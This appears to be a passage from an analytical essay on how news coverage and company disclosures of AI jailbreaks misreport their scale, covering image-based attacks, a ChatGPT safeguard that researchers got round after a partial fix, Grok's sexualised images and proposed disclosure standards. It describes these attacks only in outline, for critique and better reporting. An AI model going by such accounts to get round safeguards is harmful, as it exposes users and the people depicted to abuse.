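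To justify the comparison to a skeleton key, which opens many different locks, the researchers would need to show that one altered picture works on many models. Zimmerman reports no such result. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pictures made for one model hardly ever worked on others, although later methods have done better.

According to Zimmerman, the altered pictures "nearly doubled" the number of harmful responses. That could mean the rate rose from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%, and a business choosing a model would react very differently to the two.

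Hadi Amini, who led the research, gave businesses fairly measured advice to limit the sensitive information they share with AI systems and to check a tool's security before using it. The release's warning about "open-source or lightly protected systems" is much narrower than the one in its first sentence, but it comes near the end, where fewer people will read it.

### How three million images became "non-consensual"

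The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) reportedly did not assess consent when it estimated that Grok had posted about three million "sexualised" images, but an OECD incident entry describes all of them as non-consensual. The entry also calls the images "sexually explicit", although CCDH's count included ordinary pictures of people in swimwear.

The entry's text is marked as AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its member countries. A journalist who wrote that "the OECD found three million non-consensual images" would therefore be giving the OECD's authority to a campaign group's estimate that an AI program had summarised.

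The mistake is understandable because the best-known cases involved women whose photographs strangers had altered, and other evidence suggests that most people whose photographs Grok edited had not agreed to it. Describing "many" of the images as non-consensual would have been reasonable, but CCDH's data can't show that all of them were. *OpenAI and Google take steps to avoid abusive AI imagery*, another short account, kept the word "sexualized".

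Several of these retellings left out a word or detail that limited the claim, such as "textual" or "some". An editor may not object, because the shorter version reads better and is still close to the original. Each later writer may then work from the previous summary instead of the study, and writers seldom restore a missing qualification.

### When publicity came before a fix

Publicity may also have led to better protection. Mindgard's researchers say they reported the ChatGPT prompt to OpenAI in May and received only an automated response. They believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they could easily get round the block. OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it.

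This order of events is decent evidence that the BBC's questions sped up OpenAI's response, though the company might have acted anyway because the original prompt was already spreading online. In its headline, IBTimes UK described the company as rushing, which fits June better than May. Mindgard says the behaviour persisted after the fix. It has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards need outside testing, but that doesn't make its result wrong.

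X introduced its main restrictions on Grok before CCDH and the New York Times published their counts, so the figure of three million can't have prompted the restrictions. Earlier news coverage, the first official investigations and the count by AI Forensics are more plausible causes.

The Enkrypt AI case is less clear. Mistral promised to examine the results in detail, but that doesn't show it fixed the problem. Someone would have to run the same prompts on a later version to find out whether the announcement made Mistral's models safer.

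### Why the risk can also look too small

If OpenAI had fixed the ChatGPT weakness after the private report in May, the BBC might never have run the story. Users would have been better protected, but the public would have had one less piece of evidence about how often safeguards fail. Many bug bounties and confidential reports from security companies probably lead to fixes that the public never hears about. A year with few news reports of safeguard failures could mean that models resisted attacks, that companies fixed weaknesses promptly, or that nobody outside the companies heard about the failures.

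Companies choose which misuse to disclose, and victims may stay silent because publicity would draw more people to the pictures. Hidden cases may differ from known ones, so researchers can't estimate them just by multiplying the number of known cases.

Researchers' choices can also make the risk look smaller. Kharlapenko and colleagues had good scientific reasons for using nudity in their main comparison, but the paper's headline number therefore comes from a category that is easier to measure and may not be the most harmful.

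News values also distort what the public believes about the risk. A new jailbreak is newsworthy even if nobody has misused it, while another fake nude from an ordinary nudify app usually isn't. Regular readers of technology news could therefore overestimate how much abuse depends on clever attacks.

### Does the coverage change what people believe?

No published survey or experiment appears to measure how news about multimodal jailbreaks affects people's beliefs about the risk. The cases above show what readers could learn from the coverage, but not what they concluded. Some readers may discount dramatic headlines, and others may remember the "40 times" figure but forget which models it referred to.

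A fairly inexpensive experiment could test how disclosure affects what people believe about the risk. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups. One would read that image generators are "easily tricked", another that an attack succeeds on "up to 13%" of prompts, and a third would read a longer description with the number of tries and the results for each product. The fourth would read nothing about the subject. Everyone would then estimate how many of 100 attempts would succeed and how many people in their country had been victims in the past year. The second question would show whether readers treat a success rate as a measure of how common abuse is. Asking both questions again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

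### What a disclosure should state

A useful disclosure would name the product, its version and settings, and the date of the test. It would give the number of prompts, the tries allowed for each, the number of successes, and who or what judged them. A company that announces a ratio should publish both rates behind it. If it claims that an image caused the failure, it should also report what happened when testers typed the same request.

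Readers of a disclosure need to know whether the output was text or a picture, whether it showed a real person, and whether the tester knows of any actual misuse. A report of no known misuse is informative only if the tester explains where it looked. A tester that sells protection against misuse should say so, and should list every product it tested, including those that did well. After the developer responds, the tester should repeat the test and publish the new result alongside the old one, because people will keep finding the original headline long after a fix.

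Most of this can go in a table or a linked page, but the announcement should include enough for a reporter to describe the scale correctly. For RISE, one sentence would do: "On GPT-Image-2, 3.3% of prompts produced a nude picture within three tries, after an automated search that had already used 2,500 pictures." For Enkrypt AI's weapons test, the announcement would give how many of the 200 prompts each of the four models answered.
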